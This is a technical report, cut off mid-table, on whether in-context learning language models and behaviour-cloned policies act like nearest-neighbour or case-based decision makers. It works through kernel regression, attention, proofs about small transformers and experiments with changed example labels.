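# How in-context learners and imitation-trained policies choose actions from similar past examples

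## Acting from similar cases and acting from beliefs

A system can choose an action in a new situation in two broad ways. It can find similar past situations and repeat what somebody did in them, or it can form beliefs about what each available action would lead to and take the one with the best prospects. Economists and psychologists have studied both as accounts of how people decide. The question of which account fits now also arises for in-context learners and imitation-trained policies, because engineers teach both kinds of system with records of what somebody did.

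A language model can choose an action from solved examples in its prompt. Suppose a shop pastes twenty customer complaints into a prompt, notes after each whether the clerk sent a replacement or a refund, and then adds a new complaint with the decision left blank. The model fills in the blank. This is *in-context learning*, which means doing a task that demonstrations in the prompt specify, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

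The other is a robot that learns by *behaviour cloning*. A person steers a robot arm to pick up a mug two hundred times while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. An engineer then trains a neural network by supervised learning, adjusting it until its output for each image is close to the movement recorded with it. The trained network is a *policy*, a function from what an agent observes to what it does.

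In this report, a *case* is a record of a situation and the action taken or answer given in it, sometimes with the outcome. The recorded action or answer is the case's *label*. A *demonstration* is a case supplied for imitation, in a prompt or a training set. The *query* is the new situation.

Either the robot's network or the language model might behave as though it looks up similar past cases, even though the network holds no list of demonstrations when it runs and nobody programmed the language model to search its prompt for the closest complaint. Testing this requires an exact definition of choosing from past cases, and several conflicting ones exist.

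### Four ways to choose from stored cases

Methods that act from similar cases all start with a *similarity function*, which scores how alike two situations are. The simplest method, the *nearest-neighbour rule*, finds the stored case or cases most similar to the query and returns their label. With a single neighbour, it just copies that case's label. A similarity-weighted vote instead uses every case, adding up the similarity scores for each label and returning the label with the largest total.

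Neither method asks how things turned out. *Case-based decision theory* does. Two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed it as an account of decisions under uncertainty that takes neither probabilities nor possible states of the world as given. Their book-length treatment, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, defines a case as a triple (q, a, r): a problem q, the act a chosen in it and the result r. A decision maker who faces a new problem p scores each act by

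U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r),

where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which somebody chose a, s is the similarity of the old problem to the new one, and u is the payoff, a number for how desirable the result was. The act with the highest score wins. An act with no history scores zero.

The fourth method divides that sum by the total similarity of the cases in it, which gives each act a similarity-weighted average payoff. In *Case-Based Decision Neuroscience*, Bhui points out that this has the form of *kernel regression*, which predicts a weighted average of all stored values, with more weight on more similar cases. He adds that if memory supplies only one case, the estimate reduces to nearest-neighbour lookup. Attention, the operation by which a language model weighs earlier text, has much the same form as kernel regression.

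Back to the shop. Three past complaints are on file, and each customer later rated how the shop had handled things.

| Case | Similarity to the new complaint | Act | Payoff (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | A, replacement | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | B, refund | 6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | B, refund | 3 |

| Method | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest case | 0.8 (case 1) | 0.5 (case 2) | A |
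| Similarity-weighted vote | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | B |
| Summed payoff | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 | B |
| Average payoff | 4.0 / 0.8 = 5 | 4.2 / 0.9 = 4.67 | A |

So knowing that a system acts from similar cases is not enough to predict what it will do. Refunds have the higher sum partly because there were more of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler acknowledge that, under their formula, an act that someone has often chosen with modest success can outscore a rarer act with better results, and they say that this can look like habit.

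They also note that the formula's choice depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale, whereas in most decision theories adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing. Suppose the shop regards a rating of 3 as merely tolerable and subtracts 3 from every rating. Case 1 is now worth 2, case 2 is worth 3 and case 3 is worth nothing, so A scores 1.6, B scores 1.5, and the shop switches to A. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this zero point the *aspiration level*. Once an act has exceeded it, the decision maker sticks with that act. When every known act falls short, all their scores are negative, so an untried act scores higher, at zero. With an aspiration level of 7, the shop would choose any untried act it could think of over a replacement or a refund.

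The average is unaffected by such shifts as long as every available act has been tried before. But if an act has only one past case, the average gives it the full payoff of that case even when the similarity is tiny. If the similarity is exactly zero, the act gets a value of zero.

### What expected utility asks for

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, needs quite different inputs: a list of possible states, a probability for each state, and a payoff for each result. Each state describes one way the world could be, in enough detail to determine the result of every available act. An act's score is the sum of its payoffs across the states, each weighted by the state's probability.

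For the complaint, suppose there are two states, one in which the customer is in a hurry and one in which the customer is not. A replacement earns a 5 in both states, while a refund earns a 6 if the customer is in a hurry and a 3 otherwise. If p is the probability of a hurry, the refund's expected rating is 3 + 3p, which exceeds the replacement's when p is above two thirds. The three records contain neither p nor the rating that a replacement would have earned in case 2 or case 3. An expected-utility chooser has to supply a rating for every act in every state, including acts that nobody tried in that state. Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula evaluates each act using only the cases in which that act was chosen.

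The motivating example is a couple hiring a nanny. A proper list of states would specify how each candidate would turn out in every respect the parents care about, from honesty to staying in the job. Nobody writes such a list. Instead, the parents call previous employers and give more weight to what families like their own say.

Gilboa and Schmeidler acknowledge that expected utility theory and case-based choice can each be embedded in the other. To express expected utility as case-based choice, one can invent a hypothetical case for every pair of state and act, record the result the act would have in that state, and set the case's similarity to the state's probability. The case-based sum then equals the expected utility. In the other direction, a rich enough set of states with suitable prior beliefs can probably reproduce anything a case-based chooser does. They conclude that observed behaviour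 is unlikely to decide between the two frameworks. They treat the theories as complementary, with expected utility suited to problems where probabilities or states come naturally and case-based choice suited to the rest.

Some tests are still possible despite this equivalence, because it relies on freedom to choose the states, the cases and the similarities after seeing the behaviour. Gilboa and Schmeidler say that specific theories within the two frameworks can make different predictions from the same observations. If an experimenter writes down the cases and the similarity function beforehand, the results can show that the theory is wrong.

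### Imitation leaves payoffs out

In the usual set-up, neither a cloned policy nor a prompted language model can follow case-based decision theory, because its examples don't include the utility u of each outcome. The robot's training records contain only images and movements, and the shop's prompt contains only complaints and decisions. A clumsy grasp therefore counts as much as a clean one, and a refund that infuriated the customer counts as much as one that pleased her. Pure imitation corresponds at most to copying or to the vote.

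Gilboa and Schmeidler explain why this gap matters when they discuss nearest-neighbour methods. In a classification problem, each stored example includes the correct answer, so it makes sense to return the answer from the nearest one. In a decision problem, each stored case records only the result of the act that was chosen. If the nearest case ended badly, the decision maker presumably wants to do something else, but the nearest-neighbour rule gives no way to choose an alternative.

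If every payoff in the summed formula is 1, the formula becomes the vote. So if a robotics team discards its failed demonstrations and treats the rest as equally good, a policy that imitates by voting agrees with case-based choice on every query. A test of a real system can distinguish the two only if it uses cases with unequal recorded outcomes. Copying the nearest case can still differ from both, as it does in the shop's file.

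### The similarity function does most of the work

If the similarity of case 2 drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and nothing else in the file changes, all four methods choose the replacement. The claim that a system acts from similar cases is therefore nearly uninformative until someone defines similarity for that system.

Bhui sorts the psychological models of similarity into four types. Geometric models place situations as points in a space and let similarity fall with distance, for instance s(x, y) = a·exp(−|x − y|/b), where b sets how fast it falls. Feature-based models count the features two things share and subtract the features only one of them has. Each thing's unshared features get their own weight, so x can be more similar to y than y is to x. The third type matches the parts of two situations by structure, and the fourth counts the transformations needed to turn one into the other. These types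 can rank the same stored cases differently. Kernel methods in statistics normally assume that x is as similar to y as y is to x, but human judgements of similarity are often asymmetric.

Similarity may also have to cover acts. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) notes that the original formula gives a score of zero to any house the buyer has never owned, even one in a familiar neighbourhood. The paper therefore defines similarity over pairs of problem and act, so that experience with one act bears on others like it. For example, driving on the left in New York may resemble driving on the right in London. Bhui's worked example also uses experience with one act to judge others. A traveller who has seen Montreal, Los Angeles and Vancouver has to choose between Paris and Sydney. Montreal and Vancouver each resemble both cities to some degree, so they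 count towards both options, while Los Angeles counts only towards Sydney. Summing favours Paris by 9 to 8.5, while averaging favours Sydney by about 7.7 to 6.9.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also let the number s represent the chance that a person recalls a past case, not only how similar the person judges it to be. If a voter would call the Korean War similar to a present conflict when asked, but never thinks of it, its similarity is effectively zero. The same ambiguity arises with software that retrieves past cases for a language model, because a relevant case that never reaches the prompt has no influence through it.

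How many cases to consult is a separate choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to using one neighbour because a single best match then outweighs any number of slightly worse ones. They object to using a fixed number k because two files that each favour A can favour B when merged. Suppose k = 3, and one file has a B case at similarity 0.95 and two A cases at 0.6 and 0.5. A second file has a B case at 0.94 and two more A cases at 0.6 and 0.5. The majority in each file is A, but the three nearest cases in the merged file are B, B and A, so the answer becomes B. A similarity-weighted vote over all cases gives A each time. One can test for this difference in a prompted model by merging two sets of examples.

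### Exemplars and rules

Psychologists who study how people learn categories make a related distinction between exemplar models and prototype models. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes both. In an exemplar model, the learner remembers labelled members of a category and classifies a new item from their labels, weighting each label by how similar that member is to the new item, whereas a prototype learner keeps only a summary of the typical member.

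The contrast with rules matters more for predicting actions. In *exemplar-based generalisation*, a new case is treated according to its overall resemblance to stored cases. In *rule-based generalisation*, it is treated according to a condition on a few features, whatever else it resembles. Suppose the clerk gave refunds only for complaints that arrived within thirty days. A new complaint matches an old refund case in product, fault, tone and price, but arrives on day 31. Going by overall resemblance would lead to a refund, while applying the rule would not.

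The line between acting from similar cases and acting from beliefs is less sharp than the definitions suggest. An exemplar learner will behave exactly like a rule follower if its similarity function puts all its weight on one feature, such as whether a complaint arrived within thirty days. The disagreement is about how many features carry weight and whether the weights stay the same from one query to the next.

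Gilboa and Schmeidler hold that cases are primary and that rules are rough summaries of them. They imagine two thirsty people at a vending machine. Jim knows the rule that inserting coins and pressing a button produces a can. Jane knows no rule but remembers many occasions when this worked. Both act the same way. When the machine takes the money and gives no can, Jim has to work out which of his beliefs was false, while Jane only adds a failed case to her memory. Both then look for another machine. Gilboa and Schmeidler think this favours cases, which cannot contradict one another as rules can. For someone testing whether a system acts from cases or from beliefs, the example is mostly a warning that the two accounts may predict the same behaviour on an ordinary query, and even after an ordinary failure.

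They do not claim that people always reason like Jane. They suggest that rules best describe decisions so frequent that they have become automatic, such as stopping at a red light, that expected utility fits familiar problems that call for some thought, and that cases fit unfamiliar ones. (Later models let one agent move between these modes.)

### Behaviour as pattern completion

A more recent proposal drops payoffs altogether and uses language models as a model of people. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, treats a human decision as the continuation of a text. The person in effect answers three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The answer to the third question is the action.

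In one example, Alice is hungry, she likes apples, and an apple and a banana are on the table. The likely continuation of this text is that she eats the apple. If the text also includes a memory that Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will likely eat the banana. If it instead includes a memory that eating apples is forbidden, she will likely eat the banana again, but this memory would also change what she does in many other situations involving apples.

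In the formal version of this theory, a search retrieves the stored text most similar to a query, which is the nearest-neighbour rule applied to recall. A trained network then continues the retrieved text rather than copying it, and that text may hold an episode, a goal or a prohibition. Leibo and colleagues also let frequently recalled memories be trained into the network's weights, after which deleting a memory no longer changes behaviour. Similarly, removing a case from a prompt can change what a model does, while removing one from the training set after training does not.

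The paper accepts that theories built on reward can account for all the facts, and it does not claim a better fit to data. It argues for leaving out reward because the resulting theory is simpler, since nobody has to specify a reward function, and explains more naturally how tastes arise from exposure. It also shows that this theory can imitate a reward-based one. If the text states that the goal is to maximise some quantity, a powerful enough network will continue with the action that maximises it. But a theory that can reproduce a payoff maximiser, a rule follower or someone acting from habit, depending on the network and the text, predicts little until somebody specifies both. "It completes the pattern" is hard to dispute as a description of what a language model does when it acts, but it doesn't specify which pattern the model completes.

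### Queries on which the accounts disagree

An action that matches a theory's prediction is therefore weak evidence for that theory when rival theories predict the same action. Useful evidence comes from queries where the theories predict different actions, provided the similarity function is fixed in advance. Small changes to the shop's file produce several such queries.

| Change to the file | Copy nearest | Vote | Summed payoff | Average payoff |
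|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | B | A |
| Case 1's payoff falls from 5 to 4 | A | B | B | B |
| Case 3's payoff falls from 3 to 1 | A | B | A | A |
| Case 1 appears twice | A | A | A | A |

The two edits to payoffs don't change the results of copying or voting, because neither uses payoffs. Duplicating case 1 reverses the results of both the vote and the sum, even though it adds no new kind of experience.

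Bhui describes an experiment of this sort by Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in which participants chose production levels for a company. A row of five symbols represented market conditions, and the experimenters measured similarity by the number of symbols two rows had in common. Case-based decision theory described the choices better than a heuristic that ignored market conditions and picked whichever level had once earned the most. This is decent evidence that similarity mattered, but much weaker evidence that participants didn't act from beliefs, because the heuristic didn't use beliefs either. Bhui also reports a simulation by Pape and Kurtz (2013) in which summed similarity fitted human classification learning better than averaged similarity.

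The tester can bring in beliefs by supplying a fact that is not a case. In an example from Gilboa and Schmeidler, Jane takes road A to the airport, arrives on time, and learns on the way that road B was closed. They think it obvious that she will take road A again next week, whatever her aspiration level. The bare formula does not guarantee this. If the trip on A fell short of her aspiration level, A scores below zero and B still scores zero, so the formula selects the closed road. They repair this by adding a hypothetical case in which she took B and arrived late. The repair is reasonable, but if an experimenter allows it after seeing the choice, the test can no longer distinguish acting from cases from acting from beliefs. In the shop's prompt, the equivalent fact is a line saying that the warehouse has no replacements left. This line leaves all four case-based scores unchanged, so a model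 that would have chosen A and now switches to B has used something besides the three recorded cases.

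## Predicting a model's answer from its nearest examples

The first test needs only the model's answers. The tester builds two predictors from the examples in the prompt, one that copies from the nearest examples and one that fits a simple rule. The tester then counts how often the model matches each predictor when the two disagree. Suppose the shop's prompt holds 60 solved complaints and the tester has 200 new ones.

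1. Fix a similarity function and use it to build a nearest-neighbour predictor and a kernel-regression predictor from the sixty cases.
2. Fit a simple rule to the same sixty cases, such as a short decision tree on the days since purchase and the price.
3. Give the model each new complaint together with the sixty cases, and record its answer.
4. Set aside the complaints on which the copying predictor and the rule agree, and count matches on the rest.

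The test should count only the complaints on which the nearest case and the rule give different answers. If they agree on 170 of the 200 complaints, a model that always applied the rule would still match the nearest case 85% of the time. On the other 30, with only two possible answers, the model has to match one or the other. If it matches the nearest case on 24 of them, that is good evidence that the nearest case predicts its answers better than the rule does, since coin-flipping would do as well less than once in a thousand tries. With more than two labels, the model can also match neither, and if it often does, both predictors describe it poorly.

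The count records how often each predictor matches the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The tester can add two easy controls. The first is to give the model the same queries without any examples, because a model that can already judge complaints may match the labels of the nearest examples without using them. The second is to check how often the model gives the most common label.

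Neither predictor uses the order of the examples, but language models often answer differently when the same examples are reordered, which limits how high the agreement can go. If a shuffle changes the model's answer on 20% of queries, any predictor that ignores order can match the model on at most 90% of them, averaged over the two orders. Order matters less in long prompts. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10.

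### Choosing the similarity space

To compare texts, the tester usually turns each one into a vector, or *embedding*, and measures how close the vectors are. A poor choice of embedding or distance measure can make a model that relies on similar examples look as though it doesn't.

*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the error can be. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, the six-billion-parameter language model GPT-J got 80.5% right from examples in its prompt. Kernel regression got 78.9% with features from inside GPT-J, but only 50.3% and 52.3% with two off-the-shelf sentence encoders, which is about as good as guessing. These scores measure accuracy on the task, not agreement with GPT-J, but they do limit agreement. A predictor that is right 50.3% of the time can match a model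 that is right 80.5% of the time on at most 69.8% of queries. The encoders probably group reviews by subject more than by whether the reviewer liked the film. On offensive tweets, they did better than GPT-J itself, scoring 58.8% and 59.7% against its 54.2%.

If the nearest examples fail to predict the model's answer, that counts only against the similarity functions that the tester tried. Reasonable candidates include word overlap and the similarity between vectors from a sentence encoder or from the model's own middle layers. Han and colleagues suggest another, which they call prediction similarity. It is calculated by running the model on each text separately, multiplying the two lists of next-word probabilities entry by entry, and adding up the products. The places in GPT-J where attention to an example rose with this measure were largely the places from which they could best reconstruct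 the model's answers, although the correlations were not high.

If similarity is measured with the model's own vectors, the nearest neighbours may match its answers even when it used a rule. By a late layer the model's answer may be nearly determined, so complaints that it is about to answer with "refund" may lie close together however the model computed that answer. A partial safeguard is to fit the rule in the same space and check whether the neighbours still predict the model's answers better than the rule does.

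The tester also has to choose the number of neighbours and the *bandwidth*, which sets how fast a case's weight falls with distance. A narrow bandwidth gives nearly all the weight to the closest case, while a very wide one gives every case the same weight, so the predictor returns the most common label. Using a single neighbour has the same effect as a narrow bandwidth, and using all of them equally has the same effect as a very wide one. If the best-fitting setting is close to the wide extreme, the predictor is hardly using similarity. The tester should choose these settings on one half of the queries and measure agreement on the other half, since the best of a hundred settings will look good partly by luck.

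### Why attention has the form of kernel regression

We have reason to expect some agreement between kernel regression and a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, because a transformer's attention layers also compute a weighted average. They average over the earlier text, including any solved examples in the prompt, using weights that come from a similarity score.

From the new situation x, the layer computes a search vector q (usually called the query vector). From each example x_i, it computes a key vector k_i, for matching, and a value vector v_i, for passing on. Training sets the matrices that produce all three. The match score is

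s_i = q · k_i,

usually divided by a constant to keep it from growing with the length of the vectors. The layer then takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to one. This pair of operations is the *softmax*. The output is the weighted average of the values. If each value is simply the example's label y_i, the output is

ŷ = Σ exp(s_i) · y_i / Σ exp(s_i),

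and this is kernel regression with exp(s_i) as the similarity between x and x_i.

Suppose three examples have match scores of 4, 2 and 1 and labels of +1, −1 and −1. The exponentials of the scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the first example gets a weight of 54.6/64.7, or about 0.84. The next table also shows the effect of shrinking all the scores together.

| Match scores | Weights | Prediction | Answer | Effective number of cases |
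|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.69 | +1 | 1.7 |
| 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.26 | +1 | 2.5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.23 | −0.04 | −1 | 2.9 |

Halving the scores weakens the prediction, and halving them again reverses it, though the ranking of the examples never changes. The scale of the scores acts as a bandwidth. The last column gives the perplexity of the weights (the exponential of their entropy). *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) uses this perplexity to measure how widely a prediction spreads over the stored examples.

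They also point out that for vectors of length one, scoring by dot product is equivalent to scoring by distance. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2q · k, so a higher score means a smaller distance, and the exponential of the score is proportional to a Gaussian kernel (a bell curve). But in an ordinary transformer, different matrices produce q and k, so the same complaint can have one vector as the new situation and another as a past case, and the distance between the two has no clear meaning.

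A whole language model is much further from kernel regression than one layer is. It has many layers, each with several attention operations running in parallel, and other computations in between, and its values contain more than labels. Miftachov and colleagues removed part of this difficulty by building a model whose last step is kernel regression. They started with a tabular foundation model, which takes a table of labelled rows as its examples. They replaced its last part with an explicit kernel, made it embed past and new cases in the same way, and trained it further. On 55 datasets it performed about as well as existing models. Each of its predictions is a weighted average of labels, and the weights can be inspected. But the earlier layers compute the embeddings from the entire labelled table, so removing one row can change the embeddings of all the others. The embeddings can also contain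 anything rule-like that the model has learned.

### Similarity weighting as inference about the task

Agreement with kernel regression does not show that a model has no beliefs. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. In their account, every document in the training text comes from some hidden task, and a model that predicts text well has in effect to infer which one. The examples in a prompt are evidence about the task. Writing θ for a possible task, the prediction is

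P(y | x, examples) = Σ P(y | x, θ) · P(θ | examples),

where the sum runs over the tasks.

Suppose the clerk decides by either the date of purchase or the price, and both policies are equally likely at first. If each decision on file is three times as probable under the date policy as under the price policy, three decisions raise the odds to 27 to 1 in favor of the date policy. The answer to a new complaint is then almost entirely what the date policy gives, and calculating it doesn't involve comparing the new complaint with an old one.

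Even so, Han and colleagues derive kernel regression from it. They borrow Xie's set-up, in which text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves through unseen states and emits a word at each step. Every text x then has a matrix T_x, which records how likely each path through the hidden states is to produce that text. Their kernel compares two texts through these matrices:

K(x, x′) = vec(T_x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ vec(T_x′).

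Here vec turns the matrix into a single list of numbers, and Σ describes how those numbers vary together over the training text, so that the kernel can correct for that shared variation.

The proof shows that the kernel calculation and the Bayesian calculation both approach the label probabilities for the query under the task that produced the examples. The kernel-weighted average of the examples' labels equals those probabilities in expectation, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n examples. As long as the tasks produce sufficiently different text, the odds against the wrong tasks grow exponentially with n, so the Bayesian answer also approaches those probabilities.

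The match is approximate. The bound on the difference contains a term that grows with the distance between the task's text and the training text, and adding examples does not remove it. The kernel is also a plain product, whereas attention uses an exponential, and Han and colleagues call the correspondence with attention a loose analogy. But the derivation shows that weighting labels by similarity can carry out inference over beliefs about which task the examples come from. An expected-utility chooser would need beliefs about what a refund would lead to, which this inference does not provide.

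Han and colleagues looked for evidence that a real model does something like this by studying GPT-J's attention on SST-2. GPT-J has 28 layers, each with 16 attention *heads*, which are attention operations that run in parallel. For each of the 448 heads, they weighted each example by the head's highest attention to it, took the weighted average of the labels, and compared the result with the model's answer. The best head reproduced 89.2% of the model's answers.

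This 2023 result is less impressive than it looks. Han and colleagues chose the best of 448 heads after seeing the scores. The head's reconstruction was also right about 86.4% of the reviews, and the same part of the paper gives GPT-J's accuracy as 89.6%. Two predictors with those accuracies would agree on about 79% of the reviews even if their mistakes were unrelated. Han and colleagues also did not restrict the count to reviews on which a fitted rule gives a different answer.

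Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The tables give GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 as 80.5%, not 89.6%. For MNLI, a task with three labels, they report that the kernel is right 97.4% of the time, the model is right 38.3% of the time, and the two agree 63% of the time. If all three figures describe the same queries and head, agreement could not exceed 41%. The heads probably do carry information about which labels the model will favour, but the exact percentages deserve little weight, including those in the comparison with sentence encoders.

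### What small transformers can learn

Theorists have also trained very small transformers on artificial data and proved what the trained models compute. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single softmax attention layer can learn the nearest-neighbour rule by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error. Each prompt has N points spread evenly at random over a sphere, with labels of +1 or −1 that are unrelated to position. The correct answer for the query is the label of the nearest point. Given enough points and a suitable starting value, the error goes to zero, because training scales up the match scores without limit and so shifts all the attention weight to the nearest point.

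The trained layer still behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule on other data if the inputs lie on the sphere, the labels have bounded size, and the nearest case is usually clearly closer than any case with a different label. But Li and colleagues trained the layer on answers that the nearest-neighbour rule supplied. They proved that attention can learn to copy the nearest case's label, and left open whether it learns to do so from ordinary text.

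Predicting from several neighbours is harder than predicting from one. In the table of match scores above, a majority vote of the three examples gives −1, but sharp attention gives +1. Flattening the attention weights corrects the answer for this prompt, but in a longer prompt it would also give weight to examples beyond the nearest three. A vote of three should weight those three equally and ignore the rest. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that for any odd number of neighbours K from 3 to N − 2, and any fixed model parameters, there is a prompt on which a single attention layer that answers directly gets the majority wrong, even when the distances from the query to the examples are clearly different.

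The same layer succeeds if it can write down intermediate steps. At each step it finds the nearest unused case, adds that case's label to a running total, and marks the case as used by subtracting 2 from its similarity. Points on the unit sphere have similarities between −1 and 1, so this puts the used case below all the unused ones. The sign of the final total is the answer. With three neighbours labelled +1, −1 and −1, the total goes from 1 to 0 to −1, so the answer is −1. Wu and Cao also prove that, starting from a blank state, gradient descent finds settings that carry out this procedure when the training signal covers only the first step, though they fix part of the layer in the right form beforehand.

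Real language models have many layers, so the failure of one layer does not carry over to them. It is still a reason to run the agreement test twice, first with the model answering immediately and then with it reasoning in writing before it answers, because the best-fitting number of neighbours may differ. The type of network also matters. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that a two-layer transformer can carry out the nearest-neighbour rule with a size that grows only logarithmically with the prompt's length. A recurrent model, which reads the prompt once and keeps a fixed-size memory, needs a size that grows in proportion to the length. On a long enough prompt, a recurrent model of a given size therefore cannot be following the nearest-neighbour rule over all the cases.

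Transformers that learn a task for themselves, without the nearest-neighbour rule as their teacher, can arrive at something else. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, trained small attention-only transformers with one, two and five layers to sort points into three classes from 64 labelled examples. To make the weights readable, they forced each layer to work equally well when the features and the class names changed places at random, and checked that the model's behaviour stayed almost the same. They then read off an update rule. In every layer, case i gives case j a weight proportional to

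exp(α x_i · x_j + γ y_i · y_j),

so that cases count as similar if their features match, their labels match, or both. Each case then moves its features, and its label vector, in the direction of the weighted average of the others.

Lutz and colleagues call this a coupled mean-shift, after an older clustering method that repeatedly moves each point towards the average of its neighbours. The query starts without a label, so its first weights depend only on features. Once there is some evidence that the query belongs to a class, the members of that class get more weight and the query moves further towards them. Meanwhile, the examples of each class draw together until they resemble a single typical member, which makes the process closer to a prototype learner than to an exemplar learner. The simplified rule reproduced the original models' outputs well, with an R² of about 0.9 (1 would be a perfect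 match).

So a transformer can average by similarity in every layer and still disagree with kernel regression on the original inputs. A simple way to check for this in a prompted model is to add past complaints with the decision left blank. Kernel regression with a fixed similarity function ignores them because they have no labels to average. In experiments by Lutz and colleagues, a transformer with 8 labelled examples improved from about 75% to more than 80% correct as the number of unlabelled examples rose to 120. The tasks were artificial and the models lacked most of a language model's components, so the effect still needs to be tested in prompted language models.

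### Blocking attention between examples

Researchers with access to a language model's attention can test directly whether the model needs to compare its examples with one another. A model that looks up a similar case should need attention only from the query to each example, while a model that works out a rule from many examples would probably also need attention between the examples.

Bertsch and colleagues limited which examples in a long prompt could attend to one another. They divided the prompt into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. The query could still attend to the whole prompt. On Banking-77, which involves sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, blocks of 50 examples gave 95% of the accuracy of full attention. With blocks of more than about ten examples, adding more blocks raised accuracy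 a great deal, even though no example attended to more of the others than before. They conclude that long prompts help mainly because the model can find more relevant examples in them, and much less because it works out a better boundary between the types.

The paper's own results complicate this conclusion. Accuracy fell almost to zero with fewer than ten examples in a block, so examples do have to affect others nearby. Even so, with blocks of 50, an example can attend to as many as 199 others, counting the extra blocks, which is enough to fit a rough rule. On another dataset, with 1,169 examples, grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 percentage points. A plain lookup would not depend on the order of the examples. The model apparently encodes each example better when examples with other labels are nearby, and then relies on lookup at the end.

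Banking-77 also suits lookup, since customers ask the same few things in similar words. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) object that earlier work had relied mainly on classification, and they compare classification with other kinds of task. They deleted either the 10% of examples most similar to the query or the 10% least similar, judged by word overlap. They then divided the score without the least similar examples by the score without the most similar ones. If a model gets 80% right without the least similar examples and 64% without the most similar ones, the ratio is 1.25. They averaged this ratio over prompts of seven lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

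The ratio was well above 1 for most of the classification tasks and close to 1 for mathematics, summarisation and most of the reasoning tasks. To test whether deleting the similar examples hurt classification only by removing the right label from the prompt, Zou and colleagues replaced them with dissimilar examples that had the same labels, and the pattern remained. They sorted their benchmark into 5 *similar-sample* tasks, for which the most similar examples are enough, and 11 *all-sample* tasks, which they say require learning from the whole set.

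The evidence is fairly strong for the first group but weaker for the second, because a ratio near 1 also results when a model doesn't benefit from the examples, and Zou and colleagues found that more examples gave no consistent benefit on several kinds of reasoning. The similarity function may also be at fault. Two problems that need the same algebraic trick may share very few words, so deleting by word overlap could leave the useful examples in place. Anyone who repeats the experiment on a new system should therefore add two conditions, one with no examples and one that deletes by similarity of method. If the score doesn't drop without examples, a ratio of 1 is not evidence of how the model uses them.

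## Changing the recorded answers in the examples

Even very high agreement with the nearest case is only a correlation, since the model might have given the same answers without the examples. The next test avoids this problem by changing the examples and keeping the query the same. For the shop, it has four steps.

1. Pick a new complaint and a few past cases to show with it, and ask the model for a decision several times, since its answer may vary between identical prompts.
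2. Change only the labels, for instance from "refund" to "replacement", and ask again.
3. Delete the labels and change only the facts. Show the model past cases whose facts call for a refund, then past cases whose facts call for a replacement.
4. Check that these edits change the answer more often than repeating an identical prompt does.

A model that copies the nearest case will change its answer whenever that case's label changes, while a model that applies the shop's written policy to the new complaint will ignore the old labels. Step 3 should affect neither model, because it provides no label for the first to copy, and the policy the second applies doesn't depend on other customers' complaints.

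### Random labels and reversed labels

An influential early result suggested that correct labels hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 examples at a time from up to 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they compared. When the models predicted the label directly, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were available. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about models that take audio, which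 kept to the required answer format just as often after the labels were shuffled.

A year later, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed every label in the examples for tasks with two answers, so that each positive film review was labelled "negative". Measured against the true labels, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. This is far below guessing, so the model was mostly giving the reversed answers. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and that of the original GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing.

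Both results can hold because random labels in a two-answer task are about half right and half wrong, so their effects roughly cancel. Suppose a model adds one number from its own judgement to another from the examples, and answers correctly if the total is positive. Its own judgement contributes 2. Correct examples contribute 3 if the model relies on them heavily and 1 if it doesn't, and wrong examples contribute −3 or −1.

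| Labels in the prompt | Heavy reliance on examples | Light reliance on examples |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2 + 3 = 5, right | 2 + 1 = 3, right |
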